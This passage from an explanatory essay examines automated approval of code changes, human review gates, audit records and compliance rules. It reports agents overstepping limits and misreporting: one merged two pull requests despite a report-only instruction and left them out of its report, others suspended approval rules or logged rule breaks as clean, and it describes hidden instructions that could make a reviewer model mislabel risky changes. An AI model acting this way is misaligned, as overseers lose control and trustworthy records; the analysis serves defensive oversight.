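| the agent edits the code after approval | the system asks again | the approval covers a name, not a particular change |
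| the agent tries a deletion under a permission from that morning | the system blocks it and asks | a standing permission is too broad |
| a change contains a planted fault that passes every test | the engineer refuses it | she lacks the facts, time or attention to find it |
| a sound change arrives in the same form | the engineer approves it | she refuses too readily |

The first four trials test the software and take only minutes. The last two test the whole arrangement, including the person, and must be run together because an engineer who refused everything would catch every planted fault. The planted faults should be silent, ideally based on past incidents, since visible failures would make the gate look better than it is. Engineers should know that such trials happen, but not when.

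The company can also estimate the engineer's *d* from the share of planted faults she refuses, though a precise estimate would take many trials. Even if she refuses ten out of ten, her true miss rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, and refusing 30 out of 30 would only lower that limit to about 10%. A good result at 10 a.m. would also be weak evidence of how she performs at 6:40 p.m., so some trials should come at the end of the day.

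If the engineer misses most of the faults, the company should first change the approval request, her workload or the time she has to review it, then repeat the trials. If she still misses most of the faults, the approval step is not protecting the notes, and it would be better to keep a recoverable copy of them for a few months.

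## Letting software approve low-risk changes

If an engineer misses most of the faults planted in routine changes to test her, requiring her approval for those changes takes time and prevents little harm. Her company could let an automated reviewer approve them and save her attention for changes that could do serious harm. Several companies already do this. Whether it is safe depends on how well the software distinguishes the two kinds of change, and on whether anyone would notice if it started misclassifying them.

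### The case against mandatory human review

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) goes further than most companies have, arguing that coding agents have made mandatory human review unnecessary for the vast majority of changes. Monperrus ran no experiment and bases the argument on two premises from published work.

The first premise is that agents can serve every purpose of review more cheaply than people can. Monperrus takes four purposes from earlier research: finding defects, enforcing a consistent style, passing on knowledge, and keeping a team aware of changes. A person usually reads only the changed lines, whereas an agent can also read the rest of the file, its tests and its history, and then write an explanation for anyone who wants one.

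The second premise is that human review of agents' code gives no real assurance and cannot keep up. People approve code that looks plausible and passes its tests because checking it properly would take too long. As agents write more code, the review queue grows and reviewers check each change less carefully. As agents improve, people have fewer faults to find, but human review costs as much as before, so in the expected-loss test *d* falls while *c* stays the same.

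Monperrus concludes that an independent agent should review each change and a person should step in only when the agent is uncertain or the change crosses a risk threshold. People would still approve high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable. They would also handle changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has seen.

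Part of the second premise is well supported, since people often miss silent defects and approve many changes without comment. But weak human review doesn't show that agents review better, so the conclusion depends on the first premise, which has weaker evidence. Monperrus relies heavily on a benchmark in which agents repair bugs in public software. Somebody has already found and described each bug, so a high score shows little about finding unreported bugs. *The End of Code Review?* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a more direct test from the National University of Singapore, in which current review agents together handled only about 40% of real review tasks.

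### Whether a second model catches the first one's mistakes

If two reviewers each miss 20% of faults and their misses are independent, both miss the same fault only 4% of the time. If they always miss the same faults, the pair still misses 20%. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a writing agent and a reviewing agent from the same model family are close to the second case. Without an external specification, the reviewing agent can only check whether the code is internally consistent.

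Using a different model to approve changes helps less than it would if models' errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, and more strongly when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether adding a reviewer from another developer catches more errors in AI-written work. The sample was 30 pieces containing 150 planted errors. Ten were code, and the rest were tutorials and presentation scripts. Two separate reviews by the model that wrote the work found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another developer's leading model found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other developer's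 model, so the gain may have come from using a more capable reviewer rather than a different one. A cheap model from another developer did no better than the original model. The test was small, but even the mixed pair missed more than two in five errors.

To address shared blind spots, Monperrus recommends using several different models, with specialised ones for security. Clinton claims that Anthropic's review agents "do not share biases and blindspots" because each has a narrow task and its own context. Narrow tasks do make agents look at different things. But if the agents all run on a model that misunderstands how a payment service handles a repeated request, giving them separate tasks won't correct the misunderstanding, whereas running the code against a test copy of the service might.

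Adding more models to check the code against the specification would not reveal a fault in the specification itself, such as a refund limit that finance never agreed to.

### What review does besides finding faults

Monperrus cites research at Microsoft which concluded that review rarely finds deep bugs and is mainly valuable for spreading knowledge and keeping code maintainable. This suggests that human review is less useful as protection, but he offers the least evidence that agents can provide the benefit they would most need to replace. He lists team awareness among the four purposes of review but never argues separately that agents can provide it. He concedes that informal conversations between colleagues may decline, and suggests pair programming and mentoring to make up for this.

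An explanation written by an agent helps only those who read it. Agarwal and colleagues report that practitioners disagree sharply about whether less human review will erode their understanding of the code. The students who let an agent edit their game then knew less about it, which gives some reason to worry. A company could still maintain much of this understanding without making anyone wait for review, for example by having each engineer study a few merged changes a week. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, observes that a lone developer with no users has a different problem from a team with a ten-year-old application. The lone developer has nobody to share knowledge with, so would lose less in that respect by automating review.

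Review may also serve to authorise a change, but an automated reviewer can do that only if a person has given it the authority. The head of engineering, for example, can authorise styling changes in advance by deciding that they may merge once the software has checked them. She can't do this for changes to the refund limit, because she has no right to set it.

Monperrus considers a similar objection about privacy and fairness, and replies that these questions belong in requirements work and monitoring after deployment rather than in code review. That works for a refund limit that finance can settle before anyone writes code. It doesn't help when an agent makes the choice while coding, as happened with the shop's support chats. Crosley, in *Agents Supersede the Reviewer, Not the Review*, accepts that agents can replace the person who reads each line for defects but denies that they have replaced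 review.

### How Vercel sorted its changes

*58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a trial of automated approval at Vercel, a web hosting company. The trial covered the code for Vercel's marketing site, documentation, sign-up process and dashboards, which receives over 400 pull requests a week. Previously, a person had to approve every pull request, and the average time from ready for review to merged was 29 hours. Yet reviewers approved more than half of them without a comment.

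A language model now reads each pull request's title, description and changed lines, then labels the request high-risk or low-risk. High-risk changes affect logins, payments, data integrity, security or infrastructure, and always need a person's approval. Low-risk changes include styling, documentation, tests, reorganised code and new features that are switched off. The model has to quote the lines it relied on before it gives a label.

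Regardless of the model's output, a person reviews every change that affects 100 or more files, affects a file with a designated code owner, or comes from a first-time contributor. If the model fails or returns an unusable answer, the change goes through ordinary human review.

Vercel introduced the system in three phases:

1. The model labelled every change, but the labels had no effect. Vercel compared them with its own judgement and spent about three weeks improving the model's instructions.
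2. The company's review agent posted each label with its reasons, and engineers could mark it as incorrect.
3. The agent approved low-risk changes by itself. Engineers could still ask a colleague for a review.

Vercel also decided in advance that it would end the trial if it reverted more than 5.1% of changes (three times the usual 1.7%), if rollbacks exceeded 7.2 a week, or if its engineers turned against the system. None of this happened, and the system is now permanent.

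Of the low-risk changes, 671 merged without human review, and Vercel reverted none of them. People reviewed another 513 even though the rules did not require it, and Vercel reverted two of those (0.39%). The median unreviewed change merged in half an hour, compared with 2.3 hours for reviewed changes. The average merge time for all changes fell from 29 hours to 10.9.

The people who still reviewed changes had about five to read a week instead of 13. They started reviewing large high-risk changes after 9 hours instead of 24.7, and they raised security concerns in 27.2% of high-risk reviews, up from 6.3%. But the share of high-risk changes that they approved with hardly any scrutiny fell only from 12.4% to 11.9%.

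One change during the trial, which altered how the site redirects visitors, caused an incident and had to be rolled back. The model had correctly labelled it high-risk, and a person had then reviewed and approved it. Even when a model correctly flags a dangerous change, the reviewer still has to recognise the danger.

### What 671 changes without a revert can show

The true revert rate could be above zero even though none of the 671 changes was reverted. Vercel used the Wilson interval to calculate how high it could plausibly be. When there are no reverts, the upper limit at 95% confidence is 3.84 / (*n* + 3.84), where *n* is the number of changes. For 671 changes this is 0.57%, which Vercel rounds to 0.6%. If the true rate were that high, the chance of seeing no reverts would be about 2%.

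The 0.6% limit is below the 1% safety threshold Vercel had set, but at about 230 automatic approvals a week, it would still mean slightly more than one revert a week. The result also doesn't establish that skipping review is safer, because there would be a 7% chance of seeing no reverts even if unreviewed changes had the same revert rate as reviewed ones. Vercel claims only that skipping review made no measurable difference.

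The two groups may not be comparable anyway, because engineers chose which low-risk changes to have reviewed. They would be more likely to request a review when they were unsure of a change, so automatic approval would get the safer changes, and the clean record would partly reflect the engineers' judgement. That record could not be used to predict what happens in a company where engineers cannot request a review, or where agents open the pull requests and don't pick out doubtful changes for review.

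Some reviews of low-risk changes were useful, although Vercel calls its old mandatory review "theater". About 30% of voluntary reviews of these changes produced at least one comment. Reviewers formally asked for corrections on 0.9% of low-risk changes, several times the share that Vercel reverted. Some of those requests may have prevented a revert, though others may have been about taste.

Reverts are also a narrow measure of harm. Engineers often fix a fault with another change instead of reverting the original. A page that misleads customers, or code that will be hard to maintain, may never lead to a revert. Removing reviewers could even lower the number of reverts, because fewer people would know about a recent change when something goes wrong.

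The labels can also be wrong. The model labeled 7% of changes affecting data integrity and 8% of those affecting security as low risk. Out of 50 such changes, three or four would qualify for automatic approval, unless they touched a file with a code owner. Vercel tuned the model to err toward false alarms, but it still defaults to low risk when it finds no evidence of danger, and a risky one-line change to a setting may contain none.

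Someone could also hide instructions in the code to make the model choose the wrong label. Vercel removes invisible characters, gives the model no tools and lets it return only one of the two labels. An attacker would be trying to get a high-risk change labelled as low-risk, which is worse than the worst outcome Vercel describes, the approval of one low-risk change. The rules on code owners and new contributors protect better against this because hidden text cannot alter them.

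Vercel reported these results itself and sells the reviewing agent, so it has a reason to publish a success. The results are still decent evidence that a company can stop requiring human review of styling and documentation changes without an obvious rise in faults. They are much weaker evidence about database changes, which the trial deliberately left with people.

### How other companies limit automatic approval

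Intercom, which makes customer service software, relies more on the size of a change. According to its *AI is approving our pull requests*, software approves more than 19% of pull requests in its two main codebases with no human reviewer. Separate agents check the description, logic, safety and other aspects, and the system rejects large changes until someone splits them up. New code reaches production an average of 12 minutes after merging, so an automatic approval may well be the last before customers see the result. The engineer who ships the change must watch it go live and remains accountable for it.

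Intercom's pilot covered just over 100 changes and produced no reverts. By the same formula as for Vercel, the true revert rate could have been as high as about 3.7%. In the first four weeks of wider use, software wrote, approved and deployed 497 changes, but Intercom gives no revert count for these. It reports reverting 0.53% of AI-written changes to its server code, compared with 5.39% of those written by people. These rates don't separate changes approved by software from changes approved by people. Agents now drive more than 93% of Intercom's pull requests, so the few that people still write may be unusually difficult.

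*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's system has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. The system scores how likely each change is to cause an incident. By default, a change written by a person qualifies only if it scores among the safest 5%. For agents' changes, the cut-off is usually the safest 20%, or the safest 50% for types of task with a good record. A language model must then find no sign of risk and rate its own confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher.

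Meta also limits what each type of agent task may do. To qualify, a task must have caused no production incidents in the previous 60 days and had few reverts and few rejections by people. It then gets a daily cap of between 10 and 2,000 changes. Approved changes wait for a set time before merging, during which a person can reject them. Some changes written by people can merge immediately and get a human review afterwards. This avoids the delay, but a fault may affect customers before the reviewer finds it.

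At Meta, changes handled by the system were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused incidents a fiftieth as often. Adams and colleagues do not claim that automated review caused the difference, and the selection of low-risk changes could explain much of it. In their example of how the score works, flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would then cause incidents more than 13 times as often as the rest, even if both groups received the same review.

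Anthropic always requires a person's approval in its strictest tiers. It starts new automated reviewers in what Clinton calls shadow mode, where they only post comments for people to approve. The security team also tries to get malicious changes past them. People later check a sample of the automatic approvals, weighted toward riskier changes, but Clinton does not give the sample's size or how often the people checking it disagree with the software. He estimates that the current reviewers would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

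Anthropic is more cautious in what it sells. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a commercial version of the system that the company runs on nearly every pull request of its own. According to the documentation in Anthropic's *Code Review*, the commercial version's findings neither approve nor block a change.

GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), published on 1 September, announced that an approval from Copilot, its AI assistant, can now count towards the approvals a project requires. The feature is off by default, but administrators can permit it for a whole organisation or a single project, and can limit it to certain files. If someone adds code after Copilot approves, the approval lapses, as a person's would. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests from bots, including Copilot's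 own coding agent. An administrator who turns on both features should check whether Copilot can then approve code that it wrote.

The same question applies to agents' actions as to their code. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe an OpenAI system in which a second agent approves or refuses a coding agent's riskier actions. They warn that the system does not guarantee security.

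### Choosing the tiers

In all of these schemes, people decide how the process works instead of deciding on individual changes. They choose the tiers, the error rate they will tolerate, the sample that people check and the conditions for stopping. These choices apply to thousands of changes, so whoever makes them needs to have the authority to do so and understand their effects.

Companies disagree about whether changes to tests are low-risk. Vercel treats them as low-risk, and Assembled, which makes customer support software, considered them the safest place to begin. Meta bars agent tasks with "test" in their name from merging automatically because it wants people to oversee changes to its testing systems, although its reviewer treats added tests as a good sign. Meta's caution is reasonable, because an agent that weakens a test makes every later automatic approval less reliable. A sensible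 compromise would be to let software approve new tests but send any change to an existing test to a person.

Changes to wording are also hard to classify. Intercom's system once flagged a one-line text change that looked harmless but contradicted a check elsewhere in the code. The shop's promise of "refunds within five days" is text too, and a scheme that sorts changes by technical type might approve an edit to it as documentation. The shop could keep its promises to customers in a file owned by finance, with a fixed rule that sends any change in that file to a person.

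Once the scheme works, a company will be tempted to add more kinds of changes to the lowest tier. Assembled's *Code review bottlenecks* reports that automatic approval of changes to tests worked but saved little time, because there were only a handful each week. Assembled then extended automatic approval to other low-risk changes. This is reasonable if the evidence covers the added changes as well as the changes to tests.

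Osmani and two co-authors, quoted by Willison, describe how the Claude Code team reviews its work. They call "did a human read the code?" an imprecise proxy for asking what could go wrong and which check would catch it. A company can base its tiers on those two questions and send a change to a person when human review is the check most likely to catch the problem.

### Choosing an error rate

Suppose a company's software approves 1,000 changes a week, and two of them are harmful. If each harmful change costs $2,000, the company loses $4,000 a week. Having engineers spend five minutes reviewing every change would cost $7,500 a week at $90 an hour. If they caught 30% of the harmful changes, they would save only $1,200 a week, so automatic approval is the better choice even before counting the delay caused by review.

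That result depends on keeping expensive mistakes out of the tier. If a change that did $200,000 of damage also got through every two months, the same review would save about $8,100 a week on average, which would justify its cost. So a manager who wants to tolerate an error rate of one in 500 has to know how bad the worst errors could be. If outsiders would bear the damage, the calculation should include their losses as well as the company's.

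### What a 5% sample will find

Having people check a random 5% of the automatic approvals would catch few of the remaining mistakes. With 1,000 approvals a week, two of them harmful, the sample of 50 will include one harmful change every ten weeks on average. The company will have merged 20 harmful changes in that time. If the person checking recognises only half of the harmful changes she sees, she will find an average of one every 20 weeks, by which time 40 will have reached production.

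A random sample of this size therefore offers almost no protection, and it measures the error rate slowly. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 500 changes are harmful, the company would need to sample about 1,500 changes in a row without finding a harmful one, which would take 30 weeks. If the rate doubled, the sample would include one harmful change every five weeks instead of every ten, and it would take months to distinguish that increase from chance.

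Weighting the sample towards risky changes, as Anthropic does, puts more harmful ones in front of reviewers in the same amount of time. Suppose the riskiest 100 of the 1,000 changes include one of the two harmful changes. If the company checks 40 of those 100 and 10 of the other 900, the sample will include an average of about 0.41 harmful changes a week, four times as many as before, but it will still miss most of them. The company also has to correct for the weighting when it estimates the overall error rate, since the sample overrepresents risky changes.

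People checking a sample can do more good by looking for changes assigned to the wrong tier, which are probably much more common than harmful ones. If one automatic approval in 25 should have gone to a person, a random weekly sample of 50 would include about two of them, and the company could use these to correct the rules before a similar change does damage. To catch harmful changes, the company has to rely on checks that cover all 1,000, such as tests, gradual releases and monitoring.

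### When to stop

Vercel was right to set its stopping conditions in advance, before anyone had a reason to explain away bad results, but its limit on reverts was loose. At 400 changes a week, the usual revert rate of 1.7% is about seven reverts, and the limit of 5.1% is about 20. If reverts of reviewed changes had stayed the same, reverts of unreviewed changes could have risen from about one a week to 14 before the trial had to end. Vercel also applied a much stricter 1% safety threshold to unreviewed changes, but does not list it among the conditions for stopping.

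A better rule is to count automatic approvals separately. Suppose a company automatically approves 1,000 changes a week and normally reverts two of them, and that the faults are independent. The table compares two possible limits.

| Stop when reverts in one week reach | Average time between false alarms | Average time to stop if the true rate triples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19 weeks | 1.4 weeks |
| 7 | about 4 years | 2.5 weeks |

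The lower limit would needlessly interrupt work two or three times a year. The higher one would let through about seven more harmful changes after the rate tripled. Whoever is responsible for the process should weigh these drawbacks and choose the limit.

Waiting for a set number of cases before stopping automatic approval works badly for rare, serious harm, because the company can't wait for a fifth case. Meta's rule suits such harm better, because a single production incident disqualifies that type of agent task while other tasks keep running. When a rule stops automatic approval, people have to review changes again, so the company needs enough reviewers who still know the code. A person should decide when to restart automatic approval, after finding out what went wrong. The agents should not be able to edit the limits or the record of reverts.

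## Showing who decided, for auditors and regulators

A company that divides decisions between people and software may later have to prove that it kept to that division. An auditor might pick a past change and ask who approved it, and a regulator might ask the same after a data leak. Companies have usually answered with a record showing that one employee proposed the change and another approved it.

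Auditors call this arrangement separation, or segregation, of duties: the person who makes a change should not be the only one who accepts it. *A Step-by-Step SoD Implementation Guide*, from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, describes the core idea as preventing anyone from being able both to commit an error or fraud and to conceal it in the normal course of their work. If an employee at the shop could raise the refund limit and approve her own edit, she could refund a friend's year-old order without anyone else seeing the change, but if a second person had to approve the edit, she would need an accomplice.

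### The account and the person

For each approval, GitHub records the account, the version of the code, the verdict and the time. This record is evidence of separation of duties only if each account is used by only one person. Employees who share passwords have always broken that assumption, and coding agents now routinely break it when they work through the account of whoever started them.

Suppose the record shows that the shop's code owner approved a change at 11:04. She may have read the change and clicked the button herself, or made up her mind and told an agent to click it. Or an agent may have examined the change and approved it while she was in a meeting. The record would be the same in all three cases. If the agent decided, the approval was authorized only if she was entitled to delegate such decisions and had done so.

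*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) measures how often agents submitted approvals at Bashi AI, a London startup whose software analyses borrowers' financial documents for credit funds. Manji is its technical lead and works with two other engineers. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which an independent accountant examines a service company's controls, because prospective clients wanted to know how it protects their documents. Manji compared GitHub's records of all 786 pull requests merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026 with the saved transcripts of agent sessions on his computer. He associates 657 of the pull requests (84%) with agents. Of these, 229 carried an explicit marker, and the other 428 came from his own account, which agents used to open nearly all of his pull requests.

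Manji ran many Claude Code sessions at once, none of which had its own account. One reviewed his colleagues' pull requests and approved them through his account, usually with a script that first confirmed that the tests had passed. Another did the merging.

From 3 October, GitHub enforced the company's rule without interruption. A change could enter the main code only after it had passed the required tests and been approved by an account other than the author's. Excluding those from a bot that updates software libraries, all 263 later merges satisfied the rule. For 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from Manji's account, and an agent session had submitted each of those approvals. In 57 of the 71, the change also carried signs that an agent had helped to write it. The record for each shows one person approving another's change, but possibly no person had examined it.

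The agents were doing what Manji had set them up to do. He had made some of the decisions himself and had a session pass them on, and he had left others to sessions told to look hard for faults. He kept no record of which were which, so nobody can now establish which of the 71 approved changes a person had decided on.

The other 192 merges each had an approval from one of the two engineers' accounts. Manji had no transcripts from their computers, so he could not check whether agents had submitted any of those approvals too. One engineer told him that review agents read the changes, run the tests and draft the reviews, and that the engineer then checks the findings and decides what to post.

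### Checking the gate from its records

Manji also checked whether the approval gate had worked, without relying on GitHub's enforcement or on the company's own merge script. His check takes three steps for each merged pull request:

1. Find the last version of the change before the merge.
2. Look for an approval of exactly that version, given before the merge by an account other than the author's. An approval doesn't count if GitHub dismissed it or if the same reviewer replaced it with a later review before the merge.
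3. Find the latest run of the required tests on that version that started before the merge, and confirm that it succeeded and finished before the merge.

A merge passes only if it has both the approval and the test result. The whole check needed about a thousand read-only requests to GitHub, so a company could easily run it every night.

| Period and destination | Merges | Passed the check |
|---|---|---|
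| 21 July to 27 September, all | 391 | 103 |
| 28 September to 2 October, all | 59 | 41 |
| from 3 October, into the main code | 263 | 263 |
| from 3 October, elsewhere | 10 | 4 |

Most of the early failures date from when administrators could merge without approval. In the second period, the team repeatedly suspended enforcement during urgent security work. The check also found four merges from 1 October that the company's script had logged as passing their tests. Three had failed, and the fourth had no test run that started before the merge. The script had read a summary status instead of the result of the required tests.

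The six failures in the last row happened on 14 October, when an agent combined a chain of pull requests by merging seven of them into one another within 58 seconds. Each merge changed the next pull request, so six approvals no longer matched the code, and tests on the new versions started only several minutes after the merges. No rule covered these intermediate merges, and the combined change received a new approval and passed its tests before it entered the main code. But GitHub's history lists all seven merges under Manji's name, although the agent made them.

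The check works well for finding merges that bypassed the gate. It can't identify approvals that no person made, because the second step compares account names. All 71 merges with approvals submitted by an agent therefore passed.

### What else the records leave out

An approval record can omit a condition that the reviewer set. On 16 October, one of the engineers approved two agent-built pull requests on the condition that they include a fix for a figure that the software would otherwise accept as valid. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes merged through Manji's account with the condition unmet. The engineer later opened one of the fixes as a separate pull request. Manji concludes that a reviewer with a condition should formally request changes, because the gate counts any approval in full, whatever the reviewer writes in it.

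An auditor can also count approvals by mistake when they no longer apply. In less than three weeks, GitHub dismissed 106 approvals at Bashi AI because someone had changed the code after the review. Those approvals stay visible in the history, so anyone who exports the data has to remove them before counting valid approvals.

Manji studied his own company. He directed the agents, chose which incidents to record and wrote the paper with AI assistance. The survey covered only the two engineers, and he manages them, which may have softened their criticism. No auditor has assessed the evidence. The figure at other companies may be much lower than 27%, or higher. The central finding depends less on sample size, because any platform that records only the account will produce the same ambiguity when agents share accounts with people.

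### Instructions, permissions and identities

Telling agents not to approve or merge anything may not stop them from doing so. Manji gave one agent a research task with an explicit instruction to report and take no action, but it merged two pull requests. The agent's report did not mention the merges, so he discovered them through a routine query.

Between 21 September and 8 October, Bashi AI wrote 45 standing corrections to its agents' behaviour. Only 3 had a mechanism to enforce them, and 7 had a partial one. The other 35 existed only as text, which would be available to a later session only if somebody gave it the file. An AI model helped to classify the corrections, and no second person checked the result. The agents were using an account with administrator rights, so they could also suspend the approval rule, and before 3 October they sometimes did. An auditor therefore needs a history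 of every change to the rule as well as a history of approvals.

*A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) describes in more detail a workflow whose controls consist almost entirely of instructions. Abdo and Brom used it for nine pieces of work, including programs, books and the paper itself. After each group of tasks, a coordinating agent had to compare the project's files with a list of permitted changes and stop if it found a change that was not on the list. It reported unlisted changes in 11 of 247 checks but stopped work only four of those times. It also recorded some unlisted changes as clean, or treated the altered files as the new starting point. Most of the changes it reported had ordinary causes, such as a request Abdo and Brom made partway through. But the same agent ran the checks, judged the results and wrote the log, so nobody could rely on the log alone to know how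 often it broke the rule.

The approvals in that workflow have the same weakness. The user approves each stage in conversation, and the agent then marks the document as approved. The main conversations survive for only three of the seven projects, and one of those only in part. For the other four, the evidence that a person approved anything is mostly the agent's own records. Abdo and Brom ran all the work themselves and had no comparison group, so their counts may not apply to other projects.

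If each agent had its own account, the record would at least show that an agent had submitted the approval. Manji recommends this but explains that it is not enough on GitHub, where an account with permission to open a pull request can also submit reviews, so an agent's approval could still count towards the required number. The company can prevent this by listing only people as code owners and requiring a code owner's approval. Agents could then comment on changes, but their approvals would not satisfy the rule.

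Agents also have to lose access to people's accounts, since an agent with both logins could use either. Only people should be able to change the approval rule or the list of code owners. Bashi AI had not made these changes when Manji finished the paper, so their effect there is unknown. He cites another software project that gave its agent a separate identity in October 2026 after discovering the same problem.

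### What four sets of rules require

The rules that apply to a company partly determine whether it needs a person's approval. The four rules below differ in what they cover and in whether they require a person, an independent function or only a controlled process.

| Rule | Who or what it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, criterion CC8.1 | companies that have their controls audited for customers | a controlled process |
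| PCI DSS, requirements 6.2.3.1 and 6.5.1 | organisations that handle payment card data | people, if the code review is manual; otherwise approval by authorised parties |
| Technical standards under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, Article 17 | most financial firms in the EU | an independent function |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | high-risk AI systems | people, who oversee the system in use |

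SOC 2 uses criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Its *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) requires organisations to authorise, test and approve changes, among other steps. Criterion CC8.1 covers changes to data and infrastructure as well as software, so it would apply if an agent deleted orders directly from the shop's database without opening a pull request. The accompanying guidance places authorisation before development and approval before implementation. An auditor could therefore ask who decided that the shop should have a refund page, as well as who approved the code.

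CC8.1 does not mention pull requests or a second person. AICPA's "points of focus" describe typical features of good control, but an organisation need not address each one. AICPA revised these points in 2022 without changing the criteria, according to EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022). Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* interprets the revision to mean that nobody should be able to approve or test their own work. A company should therefore expect questions about separation of duties, though it can answer them in more than one way. Under another criterion, CC6.3, organisations should consider separation of duties when they grant access, according to Openlane's *SOC2 Framework Details*. An agent that can both approve changes and suspend the approval rule would be hard to defend under that criterion.

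PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, is stricter about manual review. If people review custom software before its release, the reviewer must know about code review and secure coding and must not be the author, and management must review and approve the change. A company can avoid these conditions by using automated review instead, but it would still need documented approval by authorised parties for every change to a production system. An agent's approval through a manager's account would not count as management approval unless the manager had actually reviewed the change.

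The standard also calls for companies to separate roles between testing and production. According to the copy published by Securitm, a small team can reach the same goal through extra procedures that provide accountability. In the standard's example, one person works as both administrator and developer with a separate account for each role, so two accounts did not always mean two people even before coding agents.

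The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, leaves the details of change management to technical standards. Article 17 of those standards requires mechanisms to ensure that the functions that approve changes are independent of those that request and implement them. A function could be a department or a role, and the article does not require a person to approve each change, so a firm might argue that an automated reviewer run by a separate risk team qualifies. That argument would be much weaker if the manager who requested the change also wrote the reviewer's instructions and could overrule its decisions.

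Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use, including by disregarding the output or stopping the system. For some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. High-risk uses include ranking job applicants and assessing creditworthiness. Writing software is not on the list, so a coding agent does not become high-risk merely because it deploys code. If an agent changes a bank's credit-scoring system, Article 14 covers how people oversee the scores and does not require a person to approve each edit. The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices that already have their own safety laws.

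Both SOC 2 and the financial standards allow for emergencies. Under the financial standards, a firm must document, assess and approve an emergency change after implementing it. At Bashi AI, 17 changes entered the main code or production without valid evidence between 28 September and 2 October, nearly all of them under a recorded emergency procedure. People approved 13 of them afterwards but never approved the other four. Manji expects an auditor to treat late approval under such a procedure differently from no approval at all.

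### A SOC 2 result without mandatory pull requests

Amp, which makes a coding agent, reportedly does not require pull requests, and its *Security Reference* states that it is SOC 2 Type II certified. In a Type II audit, an accountant tests whether a company's controls worked throughout a period and describes the tests in the report. If both claims about Amp are accurate, its auditor accepted some other way of controlling changes, which would mean that SOC 2 gives companies some freedom in how they do this.

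That is consistent with the wording of CC8.1, but people at Amp may still approve some things. Sensiba's *Independent Code Review (systematically enforced segregation of duties)* lists four ways to involve at least two people in a change, and only one is mandatory peer review of the code. A company can instead require approval of each release before deployment, prevent developers from releasing software themselves, or send automatic alerts about code changes and deployments. With alerts, the second person may learn of a change only after it has happened.

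Amp's result is therefore evidence against the common belief that SOC 2 requires pull requests, but it is little evidence of whether SOC 2 requires human involvement. The phrase "SOC 2 certified" doesn't answer that question either, so a customer who wants to know should ask for the full audit report and read which controls the accountant tested.

A company whose agents approve changes is safest telling its auditor that they do. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 merges at Bashi AI had reached production, where Manji expects an auditor to look. He plans to use the company's description of its system to disclose the approvals that agents submitted. He also thinks each approval should have a record showing that somebody with authority owned the decision, although no auditor has tested that proposal.

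### A minimum decision record

The failures at Bashi AI suggest what such a record should contain. An account name didn't identify the person who decided, so the record should include that person's name and the source of their authority. Six approvals were for code that had since changed, so it should include the exact version approved. The merge script relied on the wrong test status, so the record should also identify the evidence used. Two approvals were conditional, so any conditions should be recorded in a form that the gate can check. The decision also has to arrive through a channel that no agent can use, because an agent that can write the record can also invent the decision.

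Like a good approval request, the record should also state the effect in plain words. To identify the exact version, the shop can record a hash, a short code calculated from the contents of a file. If anyone changes even one character in the file, its hash will no longer match the one in the record.

The refund page needs two such records, because different people have authority over different parts of it.

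| | Refund rule and payment promise | New field in the order database |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided, and by what right | the head of finance, whose job includes setting refund terms | the engineer whom the head of engineering made responsible for the database |
| Exact version | hash of the rules file and the page text | hash of the script that alters the database |
| Effect accepted | customers can claim for 30 days after delivery and receive their money within five days; the shop would have refused 420 of last month's 6,000 requests | adds an empty field to 41,000 orders and leaves the employees' notes unchanged |
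| Evidence | last month's requests, run through the new rule; payment times for the last three months | a trial on a copy of the database; a successful restore of last night's backup |
| Conditions | claims for damaged parcels go to an employee | run before Thursday evening; stop if the number of orders changes |
| Channel | her own account, confirmed by touching a physical security key | the engineer's own account, confirmed the same way |

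The agent had proposed 60 days, and the head of finance approved 30. If the agent then changed the limit back to 60, the hash would differ and the deployment system would block the change. The system should also block the change if a condition is unmet, for example if claims for damaged parcels still go to the software. A condition written only as a comment would have no more effect than the one at Bashi AI.

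The website manager can record once that agents may choose the page's layout within certain limits, and the log of each layout change can refer to that record. Automatic approval schemes such as Vercel's can work the same way. An auditor who picks a styling change from last spring would find the automated reviewer that approved it, the version it examined, the rule it applied and the person who authorised that rule.

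These standing records save a lot of time. Bashi AI merged 263 changes into its main code in two weeks, about 19 a day. If each change needed a separate record that took three minutes to write, somebody would spend almost an hour a day on them and would soon be tempted to let an agent fill them in. Software can supply the hash, the test results and the number of orders affected, as long as the agent seeking approval cannot alter them. The person then only has to add the decision and any conditions.

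Even with a security key, an agent that can edit the page where the head of finance reads the request could show her a 30-day limit while she confirms a 60-day one. The request must therefore come from a system the agent can't change, and the agent must not control the browser where she is logged in. Even a genuine confirmation doesn't prove that she paid attention, so the shop would have to test that with planted faults.

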